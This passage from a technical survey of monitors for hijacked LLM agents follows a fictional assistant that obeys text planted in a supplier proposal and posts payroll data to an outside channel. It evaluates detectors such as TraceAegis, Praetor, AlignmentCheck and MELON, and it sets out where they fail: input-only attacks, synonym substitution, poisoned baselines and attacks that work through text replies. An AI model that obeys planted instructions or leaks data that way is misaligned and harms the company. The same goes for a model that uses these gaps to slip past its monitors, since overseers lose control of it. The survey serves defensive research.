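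Text matching still fails when the agent rewords what it has read. Call 7's summary draws on both proposals but may share no long phrase with either. Matching can also produce false links, since a common word may appear in two places by chance. The labels used by FIDES have the opposite weakness: in an ordinary agent, they count everything in the context as a possible origin of every later call. Apart from chance matches, the true set of origins lies between the two:

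matched sources ⊆ true sources ⊆ everything in the context

A monitor can treat a match as strong evidence and use the wider set to rule out origins. For example, if the agent had never opened the payroll sheet or a copy of it, call 6 could not have exposed the sheet's contents.

Other systems build richer links. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes AgentArmor, which turns a trace into a dependency graph and checks the graph against security rules. It also describes TraceAegis, which checks the data's history for departures from expected patterns. Zavrak notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. He also describes MindGuard, which uses the model's attention weights, internal values that indicate which parts of the context affected its output. A company that rents a model from a provider usually cannot see those weights.

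### Zavrak's test of content and metadata

Zavrak, a computer engineer at Duzce University in Turkey, tested how much a detector improves when it uses the content of tool calls. Most of his data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 34 tools and 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search. It supplied 605 harmless sessions run by eight models and 3,797 attacked sessions run by one model, GLM-4-Flash.

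He represented each session as a graph, with a node for every call. Edges joined consecutive calls and calls with a data-flow link. He then compared two ways of describing a node:

- Metadata: the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the result.
- Content: a sentence embedding of the arguments and another of the result. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

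The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

A detector can score well by recognising a task it saw in training rather than by detecting the attack. To prevent this, Zavrak trained on 70% of the tasks, used another 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%. He also ran the usual random split, in which sessions from the same task can appear in both training and testing.

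| Detector | Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network (GAT) | Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Graph network (GAT) | Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Content | Not given | 0.917 |
| Neural network without the graph | Content | Not given | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression | Content | Not given | 0.917 |
| Random forest | Content | Not given | 0.974 |
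| XGBoost | Content | Not given | 0.975 |

With metadata alone, the score fell from 0.898 to 0.640 when the test tasks were new. The standard deviation across the three runs was 0.106, so a detector averaging 0.640 may do little better than chance. With content features, the score fell much less, from 0.992 to 0.891. A company whose employees keep bringing new tasks should expect results closer to the right-hand column.

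The two best detectors, random forest and XGBoost, are tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They did not use the graph. Zavrak gave them the average and maximum of each embedding value over the session, which discards the order of the calls. At its standard threshold, XGBoost flagged 92.7% of attacked sessions and 7.1% of harmless ones. The number of false alarms a company would get depends on its traffic.

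Data-flow links may still be useful despite the good results without a graph, because the method for finding links ignored long results and most of the attacks were visible without links. The attacker changed both the inputs and the outputs of tools in 81.9% of the RAS-Eval attacks, only the outputs in 11.1%, and only the inputs in 7.2%. These are mostly direct manipulations of tool traffic, such as replacing a file path or changing a safety check's result from "true" to "false". In the fictional session, by contrast, the document store and the messaging service work correctly, and the agent itself chooses the harmful arguments after reading planted text.

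Detection was much weaker when the attack changed only the inputs. In one run, the GraphSAGE detector found 86.9% of attacks on both inputs and outputs, 81.8% of those on outputs alone and 36.8% of those on inputs alone, though the last figure is based on only 57 sessions. Monitors for connector misuse could have the same weakness, because a wrong recipient or document identifier may be a very small change in an otherwise normal argument. But metadata may be more useful in the fictional session than in RAS-Eval, because the fictional hijack adds a search, a read and a post that the task does not need.

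The results were also lower on ATBench, a second benchmark whose attacks include indirect prompt injection. It has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions, and 2,084 tools. The best detector, a random forest, reached an AUROC of 0.784. Zavrak attributes the difficulty to subtler attacks and short sessions, typically of two or three calls. A third test pooled several sources and gave an AUROC of 0.986, but some of the harmless sessions came from a source with no attacks, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the source, as Zavrak acknowledges.

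The main result may have a similar problem, because every RAS-Eval attack used GLM-4-Flash and a detector could learn that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that metadata did not reveal the model, but could not rule out that the content did. The embeddings also used only the first 512 characters of each text, so such a detector could miss planted text near the end of a long proposal.

The detector needs examples of attacks, which most companies lack. A graph network scored 0.800 on RAS-Eval when trained on 10% of the labels and 0.944 when trained on all of them. That 10% was roughly 350 sessions, of which about 300 were attacks. Training the network on harmless sessions first did not reliably reduce the number of labels it needed.

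Zavrak designed the detector to examine a session after its last call, so even a perfect version would flag the theft only after the outside firm had received the salaries. He suggests running it alongside an MCP gateway for audits and investigations. Using it before call 6 would require a new test on unfinished sessions, where it would have less evidence.

### Whose behaviour the baseline describes

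A baseline can describe one user, one type of task, one agent or all of the company's agents. The choice affects which of the fictional calls look unusual.

| Unit | Call 5, reading the payroll sheet | Call 6, posting to the shared channel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Normal, since payroll staff use agents too | Normal | Mixes very different jobs |
| Agent | Uncommon | Fairly common | Mixes users and tasks |
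| User | Normal, since the manager works with salaries | Normal, since she writes to the outside firm | No history for new employees |
| Task type | Very unusual when summarising proposals | Unusual | Few sessions of each type |

Task type is the most informative unit here, but the monitor has to determine it from the manager's request. If the monitor used the tool calls instead, calls 4 and 5 could make the session look like payroll work, where reading the sheet is normal. Scheduled agents may have no user request, so their baseline has to use whatever triggered the session. Copilot Studio can pass that trigger's identifier to the monitor.

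Narrow units need more data than they may seem to. Suppose the monitor has n independent harmless sessions of one type and none of them opened the payroll sheet. The highest true rate p that is still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n for large n.

With 30 sessions, as many as one harmless session in ten could open the sheet, but with 3,000 the limit falls to one in a thousand. A company could therefore use the task type where it has enough sessions, and the agent or the fleet where it doesn't. The link from the payroll sheet to a channel with outside members should be rare in all four units, which makes it a better signal than either call alone.

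### Attacks in the training period

A baseline built from past sessions treats whatever happened in them as normal. Zavrak assumes that the defender has a collection of harmless sessions, but a company that has never monitored its agents can't be sure it has one. If a lasting hijack like ZombieAgent had started before the training period, the monitor would learn the attacker's repeated step as part of the agent's normal behaviour.

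AgentForger would be a worse problem for a baseline that covers only one agent. After 30 days of hourly runs, the rogue agent's baseline could consist of 720 sessions, all serving the attacker. A company should compare a new agent with similar approved agents before giving it its own baseline.

To reduce the risk, the company can build its first baseline from test sessions with documents it has checked. It can then add real sessions after screening them with fixed rules, such as a search for restricted data sent to outsiders, and have someone review the rarest patterns. Limiting how much one user or agent contributes prevents a frequently repeated attack from dominating the baseline. A baseline that updates automatically should exclude sessions with unresolved alarms.

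The company should also keep earlier versions of the baseline and the records they were built from. If an investigator finds in October that sessions from June were hijacked, the company can remove those sessions and rebuild the baseline, provided the logs still exist. Microsoft keeps its audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days, and only if the customer has turned on a paid option.

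### Changes to the model or its tools

A new model may search more often, read documents in a different order or send several calls in one batch, any of which could look anomalous against a baseline from the old model. If every record includes the model version, the company can separate the two periods. Before an update, it can also run the same harmless requests through both versions and compare the traces. This is harder with a hosted agent if the provider changes the model without announcing it.

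Tool changes can have a more serious effect, because a detector may have no way to represent a tool that was not in its training data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that counts the agent's calls to each tool that appeared in the training data. A session that uses only new tools produces a list of zeros, whatever the agent did. Another kind of detector reserves a marker for unknown tools, but it never learns what the marker means if every tool in the training data is known.

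Tool coverage, the share of calls in new traffic whose tool appeared in the training data, gives an early warning. If the messaging service renamed its posting tool, coverage of the fictional session would fall from seven of seven calls to five of seven, or 71%, and the two missing calls would be the only ones that send data out. A company should therefore measure coverage separately for consequential tools. It can also group tools by what they do, such as "read a document" or "post to a channel", so that a renamed tool keeps its history. Until the monitor has enough new sessions, fixed rules and approval prompts have to cover calls to unfamiliar tools.

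### The cost of storing content

The record of calls 3 to 6 contains a supplier's proposal and the company's salaries. Storing it in full creates another copy that security staff can read and an attacker can steal. Keeping only metadata avoids much of this risk, but a detector limited to metadata had an AUROC of 0.640 in Zavrak's main test.

A company can keep different records for different lengths of time. The monitor can examine the full text before each call and then store only the document identifiers, sensitivity labels, links and its decision. The company might keep the text of flagged sessions for investigators and delete the rest after a few weeks. Deleting text makes a contaminated baseline harder to rebuild, because the company can no longer compute new features from that text. Storing embeddings would help, but they may still reveal some of the original text, so they need protection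 as well.

An outside monitor also receives the company's data. When a security provider is connected to Copilot Studio, it receives chat messages and earlier tool outputs each time the agent is about to call a tool. Before call 6, these would include the salaries, so the company has to trust the provider with the data the monitor is meant to protect. Microsoft warns that the provider may process and store this data outside the customer's region and under different policies.

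## Comparing a session with past sessions

A company that has recorded harmless sessions can score a new session by how much it differs from them. Simple counts pick out some of the seven calls, and a small probability model picks out more. Researchers have built larger systems on the same idea, which do well on agents that repeat a fixed procedure but less well on agents that do many different things.

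### Counts and first-seen rules

An ordinary request to summarise two proposals takes one search, two reads and one post. The hijacked session has two searches, three reads and two posts. The third read is weak evidence of hijacking, because another ordinary request could involve three proposals. The second post is more unusual, but it is call 7, and the salaries have already leaked by then. Call counts are therefore more useful for choosing which finished sessions to review than for blocking calls.

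*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a richer count called a fingerprint. Over the last 20 events, it records how often the agent used each tool, how varied the arguments were and how much time passed between calls, along with a summary of the system's recent verdicts. For an agent with three tools, it contains 13 numbers.

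The system can compare the fingerprint with one of two baselines. The first comes from the current session and becomes active at event 20, so a session of seven calls would end before it became active. In a longer session, this baseline would also include any early hijack. The second comes from the same user's or account's earlier harmless sessions and has neither problem.

A first-seen rule raises an alert when the agent does something that appears in no earlier session. Such a rule works better on slowly changing categories than on document identifiers. Every new proposal is a document that nobody has opened before, so a rule about identifiers would raise alerts at calls 2 and 3 as well as call 5. A rule about categories could raise an alert the first time a session about proposals opens a document restricted to the payroll team or posts to a channel with outside members.

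A company can estimate how often such a rule will fire before switching it on. By a standard estimate named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next item is new is roughly

(number of items seen exactly once) / (total observations).

If 900 past posts include 18 channels that each appear once, about 2% of future posts will go to a channel with no history.

### Scoring the order of the calls

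A transition model estimates how likely each kind of call is to follow the previous one. The monitor converts each probability p into a surprise of −log₂ p bits and adds up the bits over the session. A call with a probability of one half scores one bit, and less likely calls score more. The probabilities below are invented for the fictional assistant.

| Previous call | Next step | Probability | Surprise in bits |
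|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Read | 0.95 | 0.074 |
| Read | Read | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| Read | Post | 0.45 | 1.152 |
| Read | Search | 0.05 | 4.322 |
| Post | End of session | 0.98 | 0.029 |
| Post | Post | 0.02 | 5.644 |

The normal path of search, read, read, post, end scores 0.074 + 1.000 + 1.152 + 0.029, or about 2.26 bits. The seven-call session scores 12.3 bits, but its running total shows a problem with timing.

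| Step | Transition | Bits added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 2 | Search to read | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Call 3 | Read to read | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Call 4 | Read to search | 4.32 | 5.40 |
| Call 5 | Search to read | 0.07 | 5.47 |
| Call 6 | Read to post | 1.15 | 6.62 |
| Call 7 | Post to post | 5.64 | 12.27 |
| End | Post to end | 0.03 | 12.29 |

Call 7, the harmless summary, contributes the most. When the monitor has to decide on call 6, the total is only 6.62 bits. If a colleague asks for a summary of seven proposals, her session would reach 7.23 bits by the time her agent posts it, because each extra read adds one bit. A threshold low enough to stop call 6 would stop her session too.

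Dividing the total by the number of transitions helps with long sessions. The hijacked session then averages 1.32 bits at call 6, and the seven-proposal session averages 0.90 when its agent posts. But an average dilutes a single odd call in a long session. The monitor could instead use the highest single step, which would point to call 4. In harmless work, one read in twenty leads to a new search, so such a step justifies closer checks on the next calls but not a block.

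Some researchers model the stages of an attack instead of tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) mentions ChainWatch, which uses a hidden Markov model with six attack stages. The model treats tool calls as visible signs of the current stage, which isn't observed directly.

### Scoring the arguments

Suppose the planted text asks for less. The agent searches, reads both proposals and posts once, but it posts Proposal A's prices to the shared channel instead of a summary to #procurement. This session scores 2.26 bits, the same as a normal session, because the transition model contains only tool names.

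The monitor therefore has to score the arguments as well. Suppose the company has records of 900 posts from sessions about proposals, none of them to a channel with outside members. A raw estimate of 0/900 would make the first such post infinitely surprising. The usual correction, called smoothing, adds one imaginary observation of each possible outcome:

p = (0 + 1) / (900 + 2) = 1/902, and log₂ 902 ≈ 9.8 bits.

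The session with the wrong channel now scores about 12.1 bits. A post to an internal channel adds almost nothing. In the seven-call session, the total before call 6 rises from 6.6 to 16.4 bits, well above the colleague's seven proposals. The monitor has this score in time to block the post.

The figure of 1/902 is partly a convention. By the 3/n estimate, 900 posts without an outside channel are also compatible with a true rate of one in 300, which would add 8.2 bits and make little difference here. But with only 30 past posts, the smoothed probability is 1/32, which adds 5 bits, little more than an ordinary second search does. Adding the scores also treats the order and the channel as independent evidence, so the total is useful for ranking sessions but is not a literal probability.

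The same method can help when the manager asks for feedback to be sent to a bidder and only the text of the message reveals the theft. If 200 earlier feedback messages never contained a rival's prices, a message that contains them adds log₂ 202, or 7.7 bits. The monitor must be able to recognise the prices reliably, for example by matching numbers in the message against the rows of Proposal A.

### TraceAegis: learning rules from traces

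Someone has to choose which arguments to count. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, automate much of this work. They use only the tool calls and results that a gateway records, so they need neither the agent's prompts nor access to its model. Their running example is a clinic agent that extracts symptoms from a patient's description, looks up suitable departments and fetches each department's checklist. The method has five steps:

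1. It gives every tool a level. A tool's first estimate is the earliest position at which it appears in any harmless trace, and the algorithm lowers the levels until they fit all the traces. If some sessions call orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, those two tools end up on the same level.
2. It splits each trace into execution units, short sequences that follow the levels. A visit to both departments becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.
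3. A language model writes down the preconditions of each unit, for instance that knee pain led to orthopaedics. It then merges the rules for units with the same tools, so that knee pain or arm pain may lead there.
4. When a new trace arrives, a structural check splits it in the same way and flags it if any unit has never appeared before.
5. If the trace passes, a semantic check asks a language model whether its conditions match the learned ones. Foot pain leading to the ear, nose and throat department would fail.

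Under the instructions for the last step, a match needs at least one similar item in each set of conditions, and extra items are allowed. This suits symptoms, which patients describe in many ways. A company that adapts the method to messages should require every recipient to match.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark around the clinic agent and a second agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Each scenario has 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contain a new and malicious sequence of calls. The other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as choosing psychiatry for a patient with back pain.

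The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged traces that were abnormal) and recall (the share of abnormal traces that were flagged). The table compares TraceAegis's best result in each scenario with the result from the same language model judging the traces without TraceAegis. The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which are consistent with a test set of 300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces.

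| Scenario | Language model | F1 with TraceAegis | F1, model alone | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.965 | 0.850 | About 10 of 300 |
| Procurement | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.936 | 0.648 | About 18 of 300 |

In the procurement scenario, TraceAegis caught all 150 new sequences with each of the five language models tested, so the structural check hardly depended on the model. The semantic check depended on it heavily. Of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, TraceAegis caught 130 with the best models and only 64 with the weakest, Gemma-3-27B.

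Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the preconditions, F1 in the clinic scenario fell from 0.965 to 0.908 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.892 with GPT-OSS-120B. Without the levels, it fell to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. Flagging every trace would score higher than 0.499, since it gives an F1 of 0.667 on a set that is half abnormal. When the system did not split the traces first, the language model merged visits to several departments into one muddled rule.

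Liu and colleagues then tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on a production agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent works in five stages, ending with a runtime check and a report. The company's internal testers created 140 sequence anomalies, for example by making the agent write the report before the check, and TraceAegis flagged 132 of them. Liu and colleagues call this 94.3% accuracy, but all 140 cases were attacks, so the figure is recall. They report no false-alarm rate for the company's ordinary traffic, so we can't tell how much work the monitor would have created for its staff.

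The structural check would suit the fictional assistant poorly. In the invented model, 5% of reads lead to another search. Under the published algorithm, a single harmless session that runs search, read, search puts both tools on the same level, and because levels never rise, no later trace can separate them. The check then splits the hijacked session into units such as "search, post" and "read, post". Normal sessions contain the same units, so the check passes all seven calls.

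The clinic agent avoids this partly because each of its 18 departments has its own tool, so the tool's name shows where the patient is going. The assistant uses a single tool to post to every channel. A company could get a similar effect if its monitor treated "post to an internal channel" and "post to a channel with outside members" as separate tools. The structural check would then flag call 6.

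### Praetor: an automaton with limits on arguments

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) turns past sessions into something closer to a fixed rule. Its system, Praetor, compiles verified harmless tool calls into a finite automaton, a set of states joined by permitted transitions. Each transition can also carry a guard, which limits the call's arguments. If every past summary of proposals went to #procurement, the automaton would allow a post after a read only when the channel is #procurement, so it would block call 6.

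The gateway checks each call with a single lookup because the slow analysis happens in advance. Dang measured an added delay of 2.2 milliseconds per call, so the monitor could check all seven calls without the manager noticing the delay.

On Agent Security Bench, no multi-step or order-dependent attack succeeded against Praetor in structured workflows. *Behavioral Firewalls for AI Agents*, a blog summary of the research, reports that three of the five scenarios were of this kind. Dang also generated 1,000 chains of calls by joining pieces of harmless sessions into a theft. The automaton allowed only 14 of them, and the guards on text arguments stopped all of those.

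Fourteen is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the guards' failure rate runs from 0% to 23.2%. None of the 1,000 attempts against the two checks together succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.3%, but only for chains produced in this way.

The automaton relies heavily on its guards. When a guard accepted a range of similar values, attacks that substituted synonyms succeeded 18% of the time. Dang concludes that the defence ultimately depends on exact lists of permitted values for sensitive arguments. For the fictional assistant, such a list could contain document identifiers and channels, but hardly the search terms that employees may type.

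An exact list of channels does the same job as a messaging token limited to #procurement, but it comes from past sessions, so no administrator has to write it. Like the token, it blocks the first legitimate post to a new channel. Praetor made 2.0% of harmless tasks fail on the tested workloads. According to the blog summary, the research did not consider attackers who contaminate the records before the company builds the automaton.

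*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also restricts an agent to calls consistent with known legitimate runs, and it compares the source of each argument as well. It could then allow a channel name from the user's request but block the same name from Proposal B. The agent itself submits the sources with each call, so a company should check them against the recorded results.

### Detectors that learn from examples

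Automata and counted transitions are easy to inspect, but someone has to decide what goes into them. A neural network can instead learn a description of a normal session from examples. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) train on harmless examples, and *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) also trains on attacks.

| Detector | Training data | Abnormal sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
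|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 4,494 harmless sessions | 82.7% of 497 on ATBench; 74.0% of the 77 with indirect injection | 5 of 562 (0.9%) |
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 good plans | 91% of 836 with inserted steps; 86% of 3,802 from RAS-Eval | Roughly 5%, from its precision and recall |
| DriftNet | 9,081 labelled sessions, with and without attacks | 763 of 775 (98.5%) | 8 of 525 (1.5%) |

Skynet turns a session into a graph of steps linked by order, delegation and data flow. One network encodes what the steps are, and another encodes how they depend on each other. During training, the system makes small changes to the graph of each harmless session. Some changes keep the graph valid, such as swapping two independent steps, while others break one regularity, such as taking an input from the wrong source. The networks learn to place the valid versions close to the original and the broken ones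 far from it.

The system then groups the harmless sessions into 150 clusters. If z is the position of a new session and c₁ to c₁₅₀ are the cluster centres, its score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

S = min over k of ‖z − cₖ‖².

Zhang and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that fewer than 1% of training sessions exceed it. They never show the system an attack, so in principle it can flag one that nobody has seen before.

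Skynet's results have a serious weakness, because a detector could separate many of the harmless sessions from the abnormal ones by recognising the benchmark. All the harmless sessions came from agents playing text-based household games, doing simulated science experiments or shopping on a test website. The abnormal ones came from three other benchmarks, and only AgentErrorBench is described as sharing some of these environments. Zavrak's study shows that ATBench contains 502 harmless sessions, and testing Skynet on those would have revealed whether it flags attacks or merely unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues report false alarms only for the 562 sessions from the original environments.

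Even so, Skynet did worse on indirect injection than on nearly every other type of attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that sessions with indirect injection look most like harmless ones, and they recommend adding checks that read the content.

Trajectory Guard compares a plan with the task as well as with other plans. One part of the network learns which plans belong to which tasks. Another learns to reconstruct the sequence of steps, and is assumed to do so badly when a plan is malformed. The detector takes about 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor. Advani created the abnormal plans for the balanced test by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good plans. The RAS-Eval sessions are more independent, but the test on them included only attacked sessions, so it could not measure false alarms.

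Advani also tried simpler detectors that average the embeddings of all the steps. None exceeded an F1 of 0.69, which Advani attributes to the average hiding the few bad steps. Zavrak's tree ensembles did well with averages, but they also used the maximum of each value and were trained on thousands of labelled attacks. Averages may be good enough for a detector trained on labelled attacks but too crude for one trained only on normal use.

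DriftNet had such labels for every step. It reads a finished session and marks where the planted text entered and which steps served the attacker. Besides the text, it uses four simple features, including whether an argument contains an email address outside the user's known contacts. It found the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked sessions, which would save an investigator much of the work of tracing call 6 back to Proposal B.

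In 208 of the attacked test sessions, the agent followed the attacker for one or two steps and then returned to its task, much as the fictional agent does in call 7. DriftNet detected 98.6% of these sessions, compared with 11.1% for a simple detector based on keywords and counts. DriftNet raised no alarm on any of the 218 sessions in which the agent read planted text and ignored it. It missed 12 attacks in total. In 11 of them, the harmful steps were internal actions such as freezing a card, so there was no outside recipient to indicate an attack.

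One language model, Llama-3.3-70B, generated every session, and none has more than 11 steps. Each session belongs to an invented setting with its own user, organisation and contacts, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain also found that looking up the setting alone predicts with 86.9% accuracy whether a session was attacked. DriftNet may have exploited this flaw in the data, although doing so would not help it locate the individual steps. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* notes that the code and trained weights are not public, so a company could not simply install DriftNet and test it on its own traffic.

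### Which agents suit a historical baseline

A baseline works when harmless sessions resemble one another. In the invented transition model, most calls score about one bit or less, so the 4.3-bit search for "payroll" stands out. Suppose instead that a general assistant has 40 tools and any of them is equally likely to come next. Every call, including the search for "payroll", would score log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, so the search would not stand out.

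Skynet gives some evidence for this, despite the doubts about its test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 clusters with a single description of normal behaviour, recall fell from 94.8% to 65.6% in their combined test. Those clusters covered only three kinds of simulated environment. An office assistant used by several departments would probably need many more clusters, with fewer sessions in each.

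Longer sessions make the problem worse. If each harmless call has an independent 1% chance of being new in some way, a session of n such calls has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of containing at least one new call, which is 7% for seven calls and 39% for fifty. Trajectory Guard also did worse on long plans, with an F1 of 0.96 on plans of two to five steps and 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, though Advani attributes this to the network's fixed-size memory.

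The best results therefore come from agents that repeat a known workflow, such as the clinic assistant or the vulnerability scanner. However, these are also the agents for which a company can most easily write permission rules by hand, and a rule that blocks call 6 needs no training data. A learned baseline is still useful where the workflow is regular but too large to write down. The procurement agent, for example, has 48 submission tools, and the correct one depends on the item, the budget and the purchasing method. A baseline can also check relationships that permission rules rarely cover, such as whether the symptoms fit the department.

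A company can use its own records to test whether an agent is suited to this kind of comparison. It builds the baseline from older sessions, runs it on the most recent month and counts the harmless sessions that would have raised an alarm. If very few would have, the baseline may be good enough to hold or block tool calls, but if a third would have, it can at most help staff choose sessions to review.

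Many general assistants also do some regular work, such as preparing the same report for the manager every Monday, and that job can have its own strict baseline. For everything else, past sessions are more useful for establishing a few narrow facts, such as that text from the payroll sheet has never gone to a channel with outside members. They can't establish whether an unusual call is wrong. The first time the manager asks her agent to compare a payroll supplier's bid with current salaries, a harmless session will contain calls 4 and 5, and her request is the evidence that she wanted them.

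## Comparing a session with what the user asked for

A monitor can use the user's request as a second baseline and judge each tool call by whether it helps carry out that request, regardless of how often the agent has made such a call before. This lets the monitor flag routine calls that don't serve the request without flagging calls just because they are new to the agent.

Suppose the company hires an outside auditor, and the manager asks her agent to post last quarter's payroll figures in a channel shared with the auditor's firm. The agent searches for "payroll", opens the sheet and posts the figures, which are the same three steps as calls 4, 5 and 6. A monitor that only compares sessions with past ones would flag the post, because text from the payroll sheet has never gone to a channel with outside members.

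| Step | Request: summarise the proposals for #procurement | Request: send payroll figures to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "payroll" | Probably unnecessary, unless a supplier sells payroll software | Necessary |
| Read the payroll sheet | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Post the figures to outsiders | Wrong content and wrong channel | The content and channel she named |

The monitor has to judge each call separately. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes whether a whole session aligns with the user's task from whether each action does. Its example is a cooking assistant that records sound in the kitchen while looking for recipes. The recording might reveal useful ingredients, but a request for recipes doesn't authorise it. The hijacked session still ends with the summary in #procurement, so a monitor that checked only whether the agent finished the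 task could miss the hijacking.

Call 6 uses a tool that the request needs, so a monitor also has to compare the call's arguments with the request. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes separate checks for a call's purpose and for its arguments, such as whether a message goes to the recipient the user named. A message to the shared channel fails the second check, while a message to the auditor's channel passes both.

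### AlignmentCheck: a model as judge

AlignmentCheck is an experimental action monitor in a set of open-source security tools from Meta. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe its design. Each time the agent chooses an action, a second language model receives:

- the user's original request;
- the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, cut to a fixed length;
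- the action the agent has just chosen, with its arguments.

The model writes a short explanation and decides whether the action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It is instructed to count an action as misaligned only if it is clearly unrelated to the request and has some visible effect, and to let the agent continue in doubtful cases. In one example from the instructions, a user asks for a summary of renewable energy news and the agent opens the user's private notes, which the model should flag.

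Under these instructions, call 4 might pass as background research. Call 5 closely resembles the example with the private notes, and call 6 is clearly misaligned. All three auditor calls should pass. The lenient instructions would probably miss a subtler theft, though. If the manager asks the agent to post feedback to a bidder, a message that includes a rival's exact prices is still related to her request.

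Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on recorded AgentDojo sessions from ten models, with one type of attack. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 2.9%, and task completion fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. The drop in task completion means the judge flagged almost one in ten of the harmless sessions in which the agent had completed its task.

On Meta's own benchmark, the same judge detected over 83% of the hijacks with a much lower false-positive rate of 2.5%. This benchmark has 600 scenarios, half of them attacks, in simulated apps such as a calendar and a messenger. Smaller judges did worse. On AgentDojo, two of the small Llama models blocked attacks but also stopped so much harmless work that task completion fell severely.

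The AgentDojo result probably overstates how much theft the monitor would prevent. Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the judge flagged the session at any point, so an alarm at call 7 would count as a success even though the salaries had already leaked. The attacks were also recorded in advance, so they could not adapt to the judge. The figures are Meta's own, and the next section covers an independent retest.

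### MELON: running the agent again without the request

MELON uses an experiment instead of a judge's opinion. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next call depends mainly on what it has read and hardly at all on what the user asked:

P(next call | request, tool results) ≈ P(next call | tool results).

If the agent would make the same call without knowing the request, the call probably came from planted text. MELON tests this at every step:

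1. It gives the model all the tool results so far but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
2. It stores any tool calls that the model proposes in this masked run.
3. It turns the stored calls and the real agent's next call into embeddings, and stops the agent if the real call is similar enough to any stored one.

For calls c and h with embeddings φ(c) and φ(h), the alarm condition is

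φ(c) · φ(h) / (‖φ(c)‖ ‖φ(h)‖) > 0.8.

MELON keeps the masked run's tool calls for the whole session because that run has no user task and may reach the attacker's task before the original run does. It also ignores details that vary between runs. For an email, it compares only the recipients, and for a payment, only the recipient and the amount.

In the fictional session, Proposal B first appears in a masked run after call 3. In that run, the model would probably propose a search for "payroll", because the planted text leads to that search. When the real agent proposes call 4, the two searches match, and MELON stops the agent before it finds the payroll sheet. In the auditor session, the documents contain no instruction to post anything, so the masked run should propose no calls and the real agent can continue.

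Zhu and colleagues ran MELON on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with four kinds of attack. The success rates below are averages over the four.

| Agent's model | Attack success, without and with MELON | Harmless tasks completed, without and with MELON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1%, 0.2% | 80.4%, 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8%, 1.0% | 57.7%, 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5%, 1.3% | 74.9%, 63.9% |

The strongest attack succeeded 51.0% of the time against the undefended GPT-4o agent and 0.95% of the time against the agent with MELON, which compares only the tool calls from its two runs. When the comparison also included the text the model wrote around its calls, the attack succeeded 17.3% of the time, because that text differed between the runs even when the calls were the same.

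GPT-4o completed 12 fewer of the 97 harmless tasks with MELON switched on. Repeating the user's request after each tool result recovered most of the loss, raising completion to 76.3%, with an average attack success rate of 0.3%. In a separate count, MELON raised false alarms on nine harmless tasks, or 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website.

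The paper's title calls the defence "provable", but the proof covers a different version, which averages the results of n masked runs with different neutral requests. If harmless calls have an average similarity of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the false-alarm rate is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), provided that μ < θ.

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. The paper gives 0.018%, which doesn't follow from the formula. Reaching this bound would take a hundred extra model runs at every step. The bound also holds only if the runs err independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same documents each time.

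MELON misses attacks that don't need a tool call. Of 66 attacks that evaded it across the three models, 73% reached their goal through the agent's text response, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON would miss a theft like EchoLeak for the same reason.

### Agent-Sentry: past sessions first, a judge for the rest

Agent-Sentry combines both baselines. It judges only calls that have lasting effects, so it would let the agent make calls 4 and 5 and first intervene at call 6. As *Agent-Sentry* explains, each such call goes through up to three layers:

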